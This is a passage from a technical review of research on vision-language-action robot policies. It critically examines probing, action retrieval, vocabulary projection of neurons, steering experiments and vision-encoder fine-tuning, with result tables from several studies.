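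These results come from one pair of models and 400 frames from one simulator, and the deletion tests used one random seed. Scores for neighboring layers sometimes differ by 0.05 or more, so changes of 0.015 or 0.031 could be noise. The steady fall over the last eight layers is less likely to be noise.

Hackett and colleagues do not claim that the deletions would improve the robot's behavior. The policy also seems able to do well on the LIBERO benchmark without readable depth at the end of the decoder. MolmoAct2 succeeded on 97.5% of LIBERO episodes when Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) tested it in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*.

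### Semantic information

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, looked for information about what objects are. They gave photographs of cups, bottles and knives to OpenVLA and Prismatic and asked the models whether each object was present. They then took the vector for the object's name from the middle layers and plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional map. Prismatic's vectors formed a separate cluster for each object, while OpenVLA's overlapped.

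This was judged by eye, without a score, and t-SNE maps can distort distances. The vectors also belong to the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife", so a model could keep them apart without using the photograph. In a more informative behavioral test from the same study, the robot had to place a carrot on the board showing a named color, shape or symbol. OpenVLA matched Prismatic's accuracy on colors but fell far behind on traffic signs, arrows and weather icons. The researchers suspect that OpenVLA retained colors because robot demonstrations use them.

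Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, gave several VLAs questions that the robot answers by putting a cube on one of two pictures. For questions about attributes, states, emotions and counting, they trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the correct picture. Probe accuracy was highest in the middle layers of the backbone and fell towards chance in the last ones. For π0, it averaged 65% at the best backbone layer and 55% at the best layer of the action expert, compared with 50% for guessing.

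That pattern resembles the drop in how well depth can be read from MolmoAct2's late layers, but the study did not run the same probes on the original VLMs, so the decline may have existed before robot training. The study instead tested the VLMs with text answers, which are not a reliable baseline. PaliGemma scored 47% on color questions in text, while π0, which started from PaliGemma, scored 86% by moving the cube. π0 is unlikely to have gained color information that PaliGemma lacked, so the text score probably understates how much PaliGemma had.

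Hackett and colleagues also mention a preprint, *On the Representation Degradation in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which reports a layer-by-layer decline on semantic targets such as object recognition and proposes an extra training objective to counter it.

### Object identity and task progress in RAFT

Fine-tuning on demonstrations does not always make objects harder to identify from the late layers. In *RAFT*, Grover, Kolobov and Shah (2026) fine-tuned an existing robot policy with an 18-layer Gemma decoder on a small set of pick-and-place demonstrations. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with RAFT, which first trains low-rank adapters on descriptions of the task, such as where the objects are and how the arm should move. It then freezes the adapters and trains the rest of the language model and the action expert on the demonstrations.

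Linear probes were fitted to 414 frames from 46 episodes and always tested on an episode left out of the fitting. One probe predicted which of seven objects the robot was handling, and the other predicted which quarter of the episode the frame came from. The table gives their accuracy in layers 14 to 17.

| Policy | Object identity | Quarter of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.14 | 0.25 |
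| Before fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| RAFT | 0.51–0.53 | 0.62–0.65 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised both scores slightly, and RAFT raised them further. With RAFT, object identity becomes much easier to read between layers 13 and 15, while the other two policies show almost no change there. The training targets therefore affect what the late layers encode, and action training alone need not erase object identity from those layers.

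These results are compatible with the losses in OpenVLA, because the starting point here was already a robot policy and any damage from the original step from VLM to VLA had happened earlier. The probes cover only seven objects from the task itself, in frames on which the policies had trained. They also read an average over all tokens, including the instruction, which normally names the object, so some of the accuracy may come from the words and not from the image.

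### Action information and nearest-neighbor retrieval

Robot training should add information about actions. According to *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models*, features from pretrained VLMs are too insensitive to the robot's control actions and the state of its body. Grachev and colleagues tested for action information without training a probe. They checked whether a robot could act by looking up similar moments in old demonstrations.

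They stored about 137,000 frames from LIBERO demonstrations together with the movements that followed each one. At run time, the method takes the image vectors from one layer of the backbone, finds the eight most similar stored frames from the same task, and averages their movements, giving closer matches more weight:

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \alpha_i\, a_i.$$

The robot then carries out $\hat{a}$. This works only if frames that call for similar movements lie close together in that layer's activations. For each backbone, the researchers used the same layer for the checkpoints before and after LIBERO fine-tuning, choosing the one that predicted actions best on average across the two. The table shows how often the robot succeeded this way.

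| Backbone | LIBERO, before → after tuning | LIBERO-Plus, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 78.6% → 91.4% | 52.6% → 81.0% |
| Evo-1 | 62.1% → 87.1% | 35.5% → 72.6% |
| SmolVLA | 76.3% → 86.5% | 45.0% → 69.3% |
| π0-FAST | 86.6% → 95.0% | 58.3% → 74.0% |
| X-VLA | 83.3% → 88.6% | 62.4% → 78.1% |
| VLA-JEPA | 84.0% → 83.0% | 49.3% → 65.7% |
| π0.5 | 85.4% → 81.8% | 60.5% → 65.7% |
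| π0 | 86.9% → 17.9% | 56.7% → 2.4% |

Retrieval improved for five of the eight backbones on LIBERO and for seven on LIBERO-Plus. VLA-JEPA's one-point drop on LIBERO is small enough to be chance. The gains on LIBERO-Plus are more convincing because it alters the scenes. The backbones had trained on the same demonstrations that the method searches, so they might have become good at recognizing those exact scenes, which would help less on LIBERO-Plus. However, LIBERO-Plus mostly keeps the required movements the same, so the test doesn't show that the backbones can support new movements.

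High scores on standard LIBERO are also easier to get than they look. The same lookup succeeded 88.7% of the time with ResNet-18, a small image network with no robot training. Only MolmoAct2 and π0-FAST clearly beat that after tuning.

π0 is the striking exception. After fine-tuning, its image vectors collapsed into one cluster per task. The nearest frames still came from the right task, but often from the wrong moment in it. Since the method already searches only the right task, a representation that identifies the task and little else is almost useless for choosing a movement. In π0, image positions can attend to the instruction, so they can encode the task even when several tasks share a scene.

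Despite this collapse, the full π0 policy still succeeded in 71.9% of episodes. Its action expert reads every layer, while the lookup reads only one, so the backbone may still hold the information needed to choose actions in other layers. π0-FAST started from the same VLM and improved, so the starting weights alone cannot explain the collapse. The two policies output actions differently, which may be the reason, but Grachev and colleagues did not test this. They also note that the public π0 checkpoint performs worse than its developers reported.

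This study and the depth study both test MolmoAct2, with opposite results. Its LIBERO checkpoint is better for looking up actions than the checkpoint before LIBERO tuning, yet depth is harder to read from it than from Molmo2-ER. Because depth scores fell at all 36 layers, they also fell at whichever layer Grachev and colleagues used. But the depth study starts from the original VLM, while the retrieval study starts just before LIBERO tuning, when the model may already have gone through the first two stages of robot training.

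Even so, training can evidently make one thing harder to read from a layer and another easier. Similarly, ordinary training made the direction of motion easier to read from VLA-Adapter's last layer in familiar scenes, while the model lost most of its ability to answer questions about photographs. Running the depth probe and the action lookup on every layer of Molmo2-ER and each later MolmoAct2 checkpoint would show whether the loss and the gain happen in the same stage of training.

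## Neurons and action tokens in OpenVLA and π0-FAST

Besides using probes to test what information a layer's activations contain, researchers can examine the weights of single MLP neurons to see which output tokens each neuron promotes. OpenVLA and π0-FAST both output actions as tokens from a vocabulary, so this method can find neurons that promote actions. In both models, action tokens rank highly for some neurons in every layer, and most often in the last one. It is less clear how much of this comes from robot training, because the study that counted the tokens doesn't report a count for the original VLMs.

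### Value vectors

In the weighted sum that makes up an MLP's output, each neuron $j$ contributes a fixed vector $v_j$, scaled by its firing strength $a_j$. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call $v_j$ a value vector. It does not depend on the input, so anyone can study it without running the model. Vocabulary projection multiplies it by the decoder's output matrix to get a score $s_{j,w}$ for each token $w$. If the neuron's output went straight to the final prediction, it would change each token's probability as follows (leaving out normalization):

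$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p_{\text{old}}(w)\, e^{a_j s_{j,w}}.$$

Geva and colleagues tried this on two small language models, GPT-2 and WikiLM. They sampled 10 neurons per layer and asked graduate students to look for patterns among each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens. A pattern had to include at least four tokens. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Patterns covered 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 55% in WikiLM, compared with 16% and 23% for random vectors. The lists therefore carry real information, but people also find patterns in noise.

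### An invented neuron before and after training

In a toy example, a model has a residual stream of width 2 and four tokens (two words and two robot actions). Robot training changes one neuron's value vector from $(1, 0.2)$ to $(0.4, 1)$.

| Token | Output vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| "careful" | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Action 17 | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
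| Action 18 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The neuron's top two tokens change from words to actions. Firing with strength 2 used to cut the odds of action 17 relative to "slow" by a factor of about 25, but now raises them by a factor of 11.

A neuron's list of top tokens can change even if training changes only the output matrix. Suppose the neuron's value vector stays at $(1, 0.2)$ and training moves action 17's output vector to $(2.5, 0)$. Action 17 now scores 2.5 and is first on the list.

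In Llama and Gemma, $a_j$ can also be negative, in which case the neuron suppresses its top tokens and promotes its bottom ones. With a strength of −2, the original neuron would favor action 17 over "slow". A list of top tokens therefore describes only what the neuron does when $a_j$ is positive.

### Word patterns in PaliGemma and π0-FAST

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) applies vocabulary projection to robot policies. Only one of its three kinds of measurement compares a VLM with a VLA.

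| Models | Type of comparison | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma and π0-FAST | VLM and VLA | Patterns in the top 30 tokens of 10 random neurons per layer | Similar rates in both |
| OpenVLA and π0-FAST | Each VLA by itself | Action tokens among each neuron's top 100 | At least a few percent in every layer, most in the last |
| π0-FAST before and after tuning on DROID | Two VLAs | How often each token appears in a top 100 | The largest differences are almost all in action tokens |

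The paper calls the robot model in the first row π0, but the model is almost certainly π0-FAST because its neurons promote action tokens, which the original π0 does not use.

Häon and colleagues used the four-in-30 rule and split the patterns into two classes. A pattern is non-semantic if a shallow rule explains it, such as words that start with the same three letters, and semantic otherwise. If a neuron showed several patterns, they used the one that contained its highest-ranked token. In PaliGemma, a neuron in layer 14 promoted words for computer mice and keyboards, and one in layer 6 promoted the names of stock-photo websites. In π0-FAST, a neuron in layer 15 promoted variants of "strong", and one in layer 18, the last, promoted Spanish given names. (The paper counts layers from 1.)

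They conclude that robot training leaves the VLM's concepts largely in place. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes training π0-FAST without freezing any weights, so freezing does not explain the result. But a neuron can keep its old meaning because the robot never needs it. The gradient to a value vector is proportional to how strongly its neuron fires. A neuron for Spanish names probably barely fires while a robot folds shirts, so training would hardly change its value vector. The survival of these word patterns is therefore weak evidence that the policy uses them.

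The sample is also small. With 10 neurons per layer and a true rate near 50%, one layer's estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which is too large to tell which layers lost or gained patterns. Over all 18 layers, the standard error of the difference between the models is still about five points. The rates could also be equal even if some neurons lost a pattern while others gained one. Each neuron in π0-FAST started out as the neuron at the same position in PaliGemma, so tracking the same neurons through training would reveal such changes. Häon and colleagues don't mention doing this.

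Action tokens count as a non-semantic pattern, so a neuron that switched from rhyming words to action tokens would stay in the same class. The semantic class is more informative for this reason and because Geva and colleagues found few or no semantic patterns in random vectors. Häon and colleagues do not report a random baseline.

### Action tokens at every depth

According to *SCALE* (2026), OpenVLA has 256 action tokens and π0-FAST has 2,048. Each set makes up about 0.8% of its model's vocabulary, so a random list of 100 tokens would contain about one action token. The share in every layer, "at least a few percent", is several times higher. Häon and colleagues infer that VLAs have no sharp transition from processing the task to computing control, and that they refine their actions from the earliest layers on.

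The count does not establish this, because neurons in every layer are scored with the same output matrix. If training made the output vectors of action tokens longer, those tokens' scores would become more extreme for all neurons, and more action tokens would enter the top 100 at every depth. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the related problem that a token scoring highly for many vectors reveals little about any one of them.

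The peak in the last layer may partly predate robot training. Action tokens took over rarely used vocabulary entries, and Geva and colleagues found a small group of neurons in the upper layers of their language models that promote rare tokens. If Prismatic and PaliGemma contain such neurons, some of them may have promoted these entries before they stood for actions. Counting how often neurons in the two VLMs promote these entries would show whether this is the case.

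Häon and colleagues also state that training rewired less than 25% of the neurons for action prediction. But their layer-by-layer measurement counts tokens, so it doesn't convert directly into a number of neurons. An average of 5% could mean that every neuron has five action tokens in its top 100, or that one neuron in 20 has only action tokens and the rest have none.

### π0-FAST before and after DROID

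The third comparison is between π0-FAST after general robot training and a version tuned further on DROID. Pertsch and colleagues had already included some DROID data in the general training, so the tuning did not introduce an entirely new robot.

For each token, Häon and colleagues counted how many neurons had it among their top 100 tokens before and after tuning, then ranked the tokens by the statistical significance of the change. Almost all of the most significant increases and decreases were in action tokens. These tokens were spread fairly evenly across the neurons' top lists before tuning, but afterwards some appeared much more often and others less, as expected for a model that now controls a single type of robot.

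The ranking favors common tokens. The backbone has 294,912 neurons, and for tokens that appear in a small share of the lists, the test statistic is roughly

$$z \approx \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{\sqrt{c_{\text{after}} + c_{\text{before}}}},$$

where $c$ is the number of lists that contain the token. A word that goes from 100 lists to 120 gets a $z$ of 1.3. An action token that goes from 1,000 to 1,200 gets 4.3, although both rose by 20%. An average token appears in only 115 lists, while action tokens appear in several times as many, so they would rank higher even if words changed by the same proportion. The uneven distribution after tuning is better evidence of a real change in the action tokens.

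The 200 most frequent tokens in DROID's instructions also appeared slightly more often after tuning, by a factor of 1.2 with an average $z$ of 1.0. Häon and colleagues suggest that reading instructions during training helps the model retain these words, even though it only has to output actions. Alternatively, the words may have taken places left by action tokens that dropped out, since each list always has 100 places. A ratio for words that do not appear in the instructions would help to separate these explanations, but the paper gives none. It also combines the neurons from all layers, so this comparison does not show where in the decoder the change happened.

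### What vocabulary projection misses

The method assumes that a neuron's output vector is in the same representation space as the output matrix's input. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that this assumption may fail inside MLPs and in models whose representations rotate from layer to layer. The scores also omit a neuron's effects through later layers, so they are least informative in early layers. Geva and colleagues did find readable patterns at all depths, but their models had 12 and 16 layers, while OpenVLA has 32.

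Vocabulary projection also does not show changes in when a neuron fires. If training altered only the gate and up vectors, a neuron that used to respond to photographs of mugs might now respond whenever the gripper is near one, but its list of projected tokens would stay the same. A baseline in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) covers more of the neuron by combining vocabulary projections of its input vectors with the text that activates it most strongly. Vocabulary projection can also miss changes in what a neuron adds at image positions, such as the way MolmoAct2's late MLPs interfere with depth information.

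Even a clear list of action tokens is not enough to identify a movement. OpenVLA uses the same 256 tokens for all seven numbers in an action, so one token can stand for an upward movement or a rotation, depending on its position in the action. A FAST token can combine parts of several movements over time.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that vocabulary projection does not transfer to VLAs because actions are not words. Their argument applies to models with a separate action expert, such as π0.5, but not to OpenVLA or π0-FAST.

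*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers an "action lens" as a substitute for such models. The lens applies the policy's action output layer to its intermediate activations to get a predicted movement at each depth. This worked in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, where replacing the instruction with a random sentence generally shifted the intermediate predictions more than swapping one object name did. But the lens decodes whole activations, not single neurons, and the VLM has no action output layer to compare with.

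### Steering with single neurons

Häon and colleagues tested whether a neuron that promotes "slow" affects a robot that can only output actions. They forced small groups of neurons to fire at a fixed strength while the policy ran.

The best-controlled test used π0-FAST on a physical arm. The researchers tuned it on demonstrations that varied in height and speed, with instructions that didn't mention the variation. They then chose six neurons for each concept by searching each neuron's top 10 tokens for words such as "low" or "slow". Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Steering the "high" neurons, the "fast" neurons or six random neurons made little difference. Adding the words to the prompt had a weaker effect than steering. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions, so the steering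 results are for predicted movements.

However, the random neurons are an imperfect control. If the paper numbers its neurons layer by layer, 21 of the 24 chosen ones are in layers 14 to 16 (counting from 0), just below the last layer. Only about one in six random neurons would be in those layers, so the chosen neurons may have had more effect partly because of their depth. Random neurons from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

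In simulation, the researchers steered OpenVLA with "fast" and "slow" neurons. The arm moved 28% further on average with the "fast" ones. They call the effect consistent, but the reported effect sizes range from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one comparison showed no advantage for "fast". They also steered with "up" neurons from different depths:

| Source of the "up" neurons | Average displacement |
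|---|---|
| Layers 0–15 | 0.007 |
| Layers 16–31 | 0.086 |
| All layers | 0.098 |

This fits the idea that late layers control movement more directly. But the neurons were selected by vocabulary projection, which is least reliable in early layers, so the early group may not have represented "up" very well. The other two groups also overlap in depth, since nine of the ten "up" neurons that the paper lists for the whole model are in the upper half.

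Fixed-strength steering of OpenVLA produced much weaker results in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026). At a strength of 10, the arm's average height changed by less than 2% in every LIBERO suite. At 20, it fell in all four suites, although the aim was to raise it. Average task success dropped from 71% to 27% in the height tests and to under 2% in the speed tests. Strong steering can evidently disrupt a policy without producing the intended behavior. This is not an exact replication, since Babu and colleagues select neurons for six directions together, including both "up" and "down", and do not say whether the fixed-strength tests used that set.

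They also argue that no single neuron can directly control speed, because OpenVLA's input covers only the current moment and speed depends on several moments. This argument is convincing for acceleration or smoothness but too strong for speed, because each OpenVLA action sets the size of the next movement. When actions come at a constant rate, larger movements make the arm faster.

Steering shows that some word neurons can affect movement when forced to fire, but not that the policy normally relies on them. Some may do so by promoting action tokens directly. An OpenVLA neuron whose top token is "up" has an action token in second place, and two of the neurons chosen for π0-FAST mix speed words with action tokens. Most of the steered neurons promote only words, however, so the experiments hardly test the neurons that promote actions. A more direct test of what robot training changed would be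 to find neurons whose top tokens went from words to actions, restore their old value vectors from the VLM, and measure how much worse the robot performs. Researchers could also check whether these neurons are the MLP channels whose weights changed far more than their neighbors' in OpenVLA.

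## How much the vision encoder changes and needs to change

Most of the comparisons so far measure the language decoder, so they could miss an important change in the vision encoder. The weight maps show that the vision encoders of OpenVLA and π0.5 changed too, but not whether they changed more than the decoders. The drift at OpenVLA's image positions may have started in its encoders. In experiments, many policies perform badly when the vision encoder is frozen. There is much less evidence about how much the encoder changes when it is trained, or whether that change destroys the VLM's pretrained knowledge.

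### Robot training with a frozen encoder

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, turned a range of VLMs into robot policies using the same minimal method. They added one new token to the input and passed its final vector to a small MLP, which outputs the next few actions. The new parts make up less than 1% of the weights. The policy gets a single camera image and no information about the robot's joints, so it depends heavily on vision.

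For three VLMs, they also froze either the vision encoder or the word embeddings during robot training. The table below gives two scores for each version. The first is the average number of tasks the policy completes out of five in a row in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark whose test scene differs in color from the training scenes. The second is the success rate in Simpler, where a policy trained on recordings of a real arm is tested in simulation.

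| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 3.86 / 48.0% | 4.06 / 46.8% | 3.51 / 55.3% |
| Vision encoder frozen | 2.86 / 24.0% | 2.82 / 25.5% | 0.50 / 13.3% |
| Word embeddings frozen | 3.85 / 46.9% | 3.87 / 49.0% | 3.49 / 52.3% |
| All weights trained from random values | 1.38 / 15.8% | 1.77 / 18.2% | 1.13 / 14.5% |

Freezing the vision encoder lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 1.0 and 1.2 tasks on CALVIN and by 24 and 21 points on Simpler. PaliGemma, the VLM behind π0 and π0.5, dropped by 3.0 tasks and 42 points. On CALVIN, it did worse with its pretrained encoder frozen than with no pretraining, so its pretraining helped there only if the encoder was fine-tuned.

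The number of trainable weights does not explain the loss. With its encoder frozen, the larger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable weights, twice as many as the smaller model has in total, but it scored far below the fully trained smaller model. Low image resolution does not explain the loss either, because the loss on CALVIN grew slightly when the researchers used larger images.

Freezing the word embeddings made little difference. The Simpler scores come from only 96 trials each, so changes of one to three points could easily be due to chance. The largest drop on CALVIN was 0.18 tasks, for the larger Qwen model.

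Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that the vision encoder needs to adapt, but not that it needs to adapt more than the decoder. Their conclusion that the main bottleneck is the visual module rather than the language component goes further than their comparison supports. They did not freeze the decoder's attention and MLP layers, and robot instructions use only a few of the word embeddings.

### Simulated images or robot control

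An encoder trained on web photographs might need to change only because simulated scenes look unfamiliar. To test this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict FAST action tokens from BridgeV2, a collection of real robot recordings, with its encoder either frozen or trainable. They then turned the model into a policy with the usual training and measured its success in Simpler.

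| Extra training on action tokens | Encoder frozen in policy training | Encoder trained in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Decoder only | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Decoder and encoder | 45.7% | 59.4% |

Freezing the encoder did much less harm when it had first been allowed to learn from the action tokens. This extra round of training recovered 18 of the 29 points otherwise lost to freezing. All the training images were real, so the encoder must have needed something besides familiarity with simulated graphics.

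The researchers infer that robot control requires different visual features than question answering does. That is plausible, but the encoder may also have adapted to the particular camera, arm and tables in BridgeV2. Training the encoder on the same images with captions instead of actions would help test this. If that recovered as much performance, adaptation to the look of the recordings would be the better explanation.

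Not every policy needs its encoder to adapt this much. VLA-Adapter did fairly well on the original LIBERO tasks with its whole backbone frozen. One possible reason is that its action head takes input from every decoder layer, while the policies in *VLM4VLA* use one vector from the last layer. Using more layers may give an action head access to usable information already in a frozen backbone.

### Freezing results on a physical arm

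Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned π0 to insert bolts, pick parts from a tray and press a bearing into its housing. They collected 800 demonstrations on an industrial arm and tested each version 20 times per task. They scored each version by the average share of a task's steps that the robot completed. π0 scored zero before fine-tuning.

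| Vision encoder (SigLIP) | Decoder | Action expert | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Fully trained | Fully trained | 0.76 |
| Fully trained | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.74 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.43 |
| Frozen | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.14 |
| Frozen | Frozen | Fully trained | 0.15 |

Freezing SigLIP alone reduced progress from 0.74 to 0.14. π0 had already trained on a large amount of robot data, so its encoder had presumably adapted to robots in general, but it still had to adapt again to this arm and its cameras.

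Ferchau and colleagues describe the last row as freezing the VLM, and conclude that both "semantic and visual plasticity" are necessary. But that version had only 315 million trainable parameters, about the size of the action expert, so SigLIP must have been frozen as well. The frozen encoder could explain the whole failure. Training the decoder with LoRA while SigLIP stayed frozen gave almost the same score, so it remains unclear whether the decoder needs to change. Training SigLIP and the action expert while freezing only the decoder would test this.

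### The spread of an update and its size

Ferchau and colleagues also examined the weight changes from full fine-tuning. For each MLP matrix, they subtracted the old weights from the new ones and computed the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the difference $\Delta W$. They then counted how many directions it takes to capture 95% of the update's energy, meaning the sum of its squared singular values. This is the smallest $k$ for which

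$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2 \ \ge\ 0.95 \sum_i \sigma_i^2.$$

| MLPs | Directions needed, average | Share of the maximum possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 597 | 52% |
| Decoder | 1,402 | 47% |
| Action expert | 441 | 31% |

SigLIP's update is the most spread out relative to the size of its matrices, but it is not necessarily the largest, because $k$ stays the same if every singular value doubles. For example, an update with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 is about 50 times as large as one with four singular values of 0.1. Yet a single direction captures 97% of the larger update's energy, while the smaller one needs all four directions to reach 95%.

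In the layer-by-layer results, the decoder's last MLP needs far more directions than the others, about 3,500 out of 4,096 for its input matrices (which the analysis apparently stacks into one) and 1,800 out of 2,048 for its output matrix. Ferchau and colleagues suggest that this layer has to change a lot because PaliGemma originally used it to predict words.

However, the last MLP receives no gradient from π0's flow-matching loss, so its weights should hardly change. By a standard result on random matrices, pure noise in matrices of these shapes would need about 3,500 and 1,840 directions, almost exactly what the study found. The spike may therefore reflect tiny rounding differences between the two saved checkpoints. This inference would be easy to check, because subtracting one checkpoint from the other, as the study did, also gives the size of the change. Leaving that layer out would lower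 the decoder's average from 47% to about 45%. The paper's text gives no comparable breakdown for SigLIP's 27 layers.

The high rank of its updates also doesn't explain very well why SigLIP did poorly with LoRA. At rank 32, LoRA can capture at most about 37% of the energy in the decoder's MLP updates, yet the policy with LoRA in its decoder and action expert performed about as well as the fully trained one. The researchers suggest that much of an update spread across many directions may be irrelevant to the task.

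None of this shows whether the encoder changed more than the decoder. The component-by-component comparison by Syed and colleagues comes closer, but their models, like π0 here, were already VLAs. A direct comparison for the original step from VLM to VLA would require measuring each component's absolute and relative change between the same two checkpoints.

### Evidence of damage to visual knowledge

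Even if the encoder has to change, it might lose information in the process that the robot needs in unfamiliar situations. Kachaev and colleagues argue in *Don't Blind Your VLA* that robot training degrades visual representations, but most of their evidence concerns image and text tokens inside the decoder.

They compared attention maps from the middle decoder layers, 14 to 24, where they found the clearest link between a question and the object it names. Qwen2.5-VL's attention stayed on the object, while that of a fine-tuned OpenVLA spread into the background and onto other objects. But OpenVLA started from Prismatic, not Qwen2.5-VL, so without the same maps for Prismatic, it is unclear how much of the difference robot training caused.

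Their carrot-placing tests do use Prismatic as the baseline. OpenVLA scored 38 points below Prismatic on public information signs, 30 on weather icons, 21 on arrows, and 19 each on shapes and traffic signs. The gap was only 7 points for laundry symbols and 2 for odd and even numbers. But Prismatic answered in words and OpenVLA by moving the arm, so some of the gap may come from difficulty connecting a recognized symbol to a movement. Any loss of recognition could be in the encoders, the projector or the decoder.

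The closest evidence about the encoder comes from a linear classifier trained on visual features to recognize 100 kinds of objects in photographs. It reached 79.9% with OpenVLA's features and 77.5% after OpenVLA underwent ordinary fine-tuning on new demonstrations. The features came from "intermediate visual layers", which could mean the encoder or the image positions in the decoder. The paper reports no score for Prismatic, so the 2.4-point drop measures only the effect of the later fine-tuning.

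When Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with its vision encoder frozen, its success rate was only 1% to 5% in all 13 test conditions, compared with 23% to 81% after ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to a growing mismatch between the frozen features and the changing action components. That explanation is incomplete, because the rest of the model trained on the frozen features throughout and could have adapted to them. The result is also surprisingly bad given that the encoder had already been through OpenVLA's robot training.

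### Aligning a middle layer with another vision model

Instead of freezing anything, Kachaev and colleagues add a penalty that pulls OpenVLA's image tokens towards the features of C-RADIOv3, a separate vision model that stays frozen. If $h_j$ is the vector for image patch $j$ at decoder layer 16, $z_j$ is C-RADIOv3's vector for that patch, and $P$ is a fixed network that matches their widths, the penalty is

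$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos\left(P(h_j),\, z_j\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of patches. It enters the total loss with a weight of 0.2. The table averages success over three groups of test conditions: new objects and instructions, new textures and image noise, and new starting positions or objects that move during the task.

| Fine-tuning | Objects and instructions | Visual changes | Positions and movement |
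|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Encoder output aligned | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Decoder layer 16 aligned | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Aligning layer 16 helped more than aligning the encoder's output. The researchers conclude that the main damage occurs in the middle-to-late decoder layers, where image and text mix, rather than in the encoder. But the alignment penalty at layer 16 also sends gradients back through the encoder, so it can improve both the encoder and the decoder, while a penalty on the encoder's output cannot directly constrain the decoder.

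The SigLIP results also cast doubt on whether the method works by preserving old knowledge. If it did, SigLIP should be a good target, since it is one of the two encoders OpenVLA started with. But the averages with it were 0.54, 0.65 and 0.35, about the same as for ordinary fine-tuning, and the paper's more detailed results for SigLIP are worse. C-RADIOv3 may have helped mainly by supplying better features than OpenVLA had even before fine-tuning. The classifier results fit this, because the aligned model reached 82.1%, above OpenVLA's score before fine-tuning.

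The evidence for layer 16 is also mixed. It gave the best results for new objects and instructions, but layer 20 did slightly better on the other two groups in the detailed results.

### What tuning vision alone can achieve

When researchers train only the visual part of a finished policy, any change in behavior must come from the altered visual features. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* to adapt π0.5 to new camera positions, using one demonstration per task.

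Their smallest method leaves the encoder alone. It rescales and shifts each feature of the visual tokens before they enter the decoder:

$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta.$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have 2,048 numbers each and are the same for every image. These 4,096 parameters raised success on LIBERO from 48.5% to 87.1%. Using 4.7 million parameters for low-rank updates inside SigLIP instead raised it to 90.8%. LoRA across the policy used 467 million parameters and reached 90.3%.

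For a new camera position, a simple correction to SigLIP's output achieved about nine tenths of the improvement without changing the encoder's weights. On the industrial arm, by contrast, even rank-32 updates to SigLIP were not enough. Li and colleagues changed only the view of familiar tasks, while the industrial arm involved new tasks, cameras and movements. How much the encoder needs to change evidently depends on what else is new.

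### The cost under other conditions

Adapting a policy's vision to one condition can make the policy worse under others. In *VLA-Retain*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned the vision encoder and projector of five policies already trained on LIBERO and kept everything else frozen. They tested each policy before and after tuning, using the same 10,030 LIBERO-Plus episodes, which cover seven kinds of change. The table shows the results when the tuning data contained new camera views.

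| Policy | Success with new camera views | Average change in the other six conditions (points) | Change on original LIBERO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.2% → 94.5% | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| π0.5 | 70.7% → 92.7% | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 80.8% → 83.4% | −5.2 | −0.3 |
| NORA-1.5 | 6.0% → 34.7% | −10.1 | −13.4 |
| X-VLA | 19.6% → 89.0% | −4.6 | −3.8 |

π0.5 gained 22 points at little cost, although its success on noisy images fell by 3.9. When the researchers tuned on noisy images instead, it gained 10.2 points on those and lost 1.3 on average elsewhere. Across all ten combinations of policy and tuning data, the average change in the other conditions was negative in eight, and clearly below zero in six.

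Success with reworded instructions fell in nine of the ten combinations, even though the language decoder was frozen. The altered visual features must have made the policies less reliable at following unfamiliar wording. Robot training can therefore reduce language ability without changing the decoder's weights.

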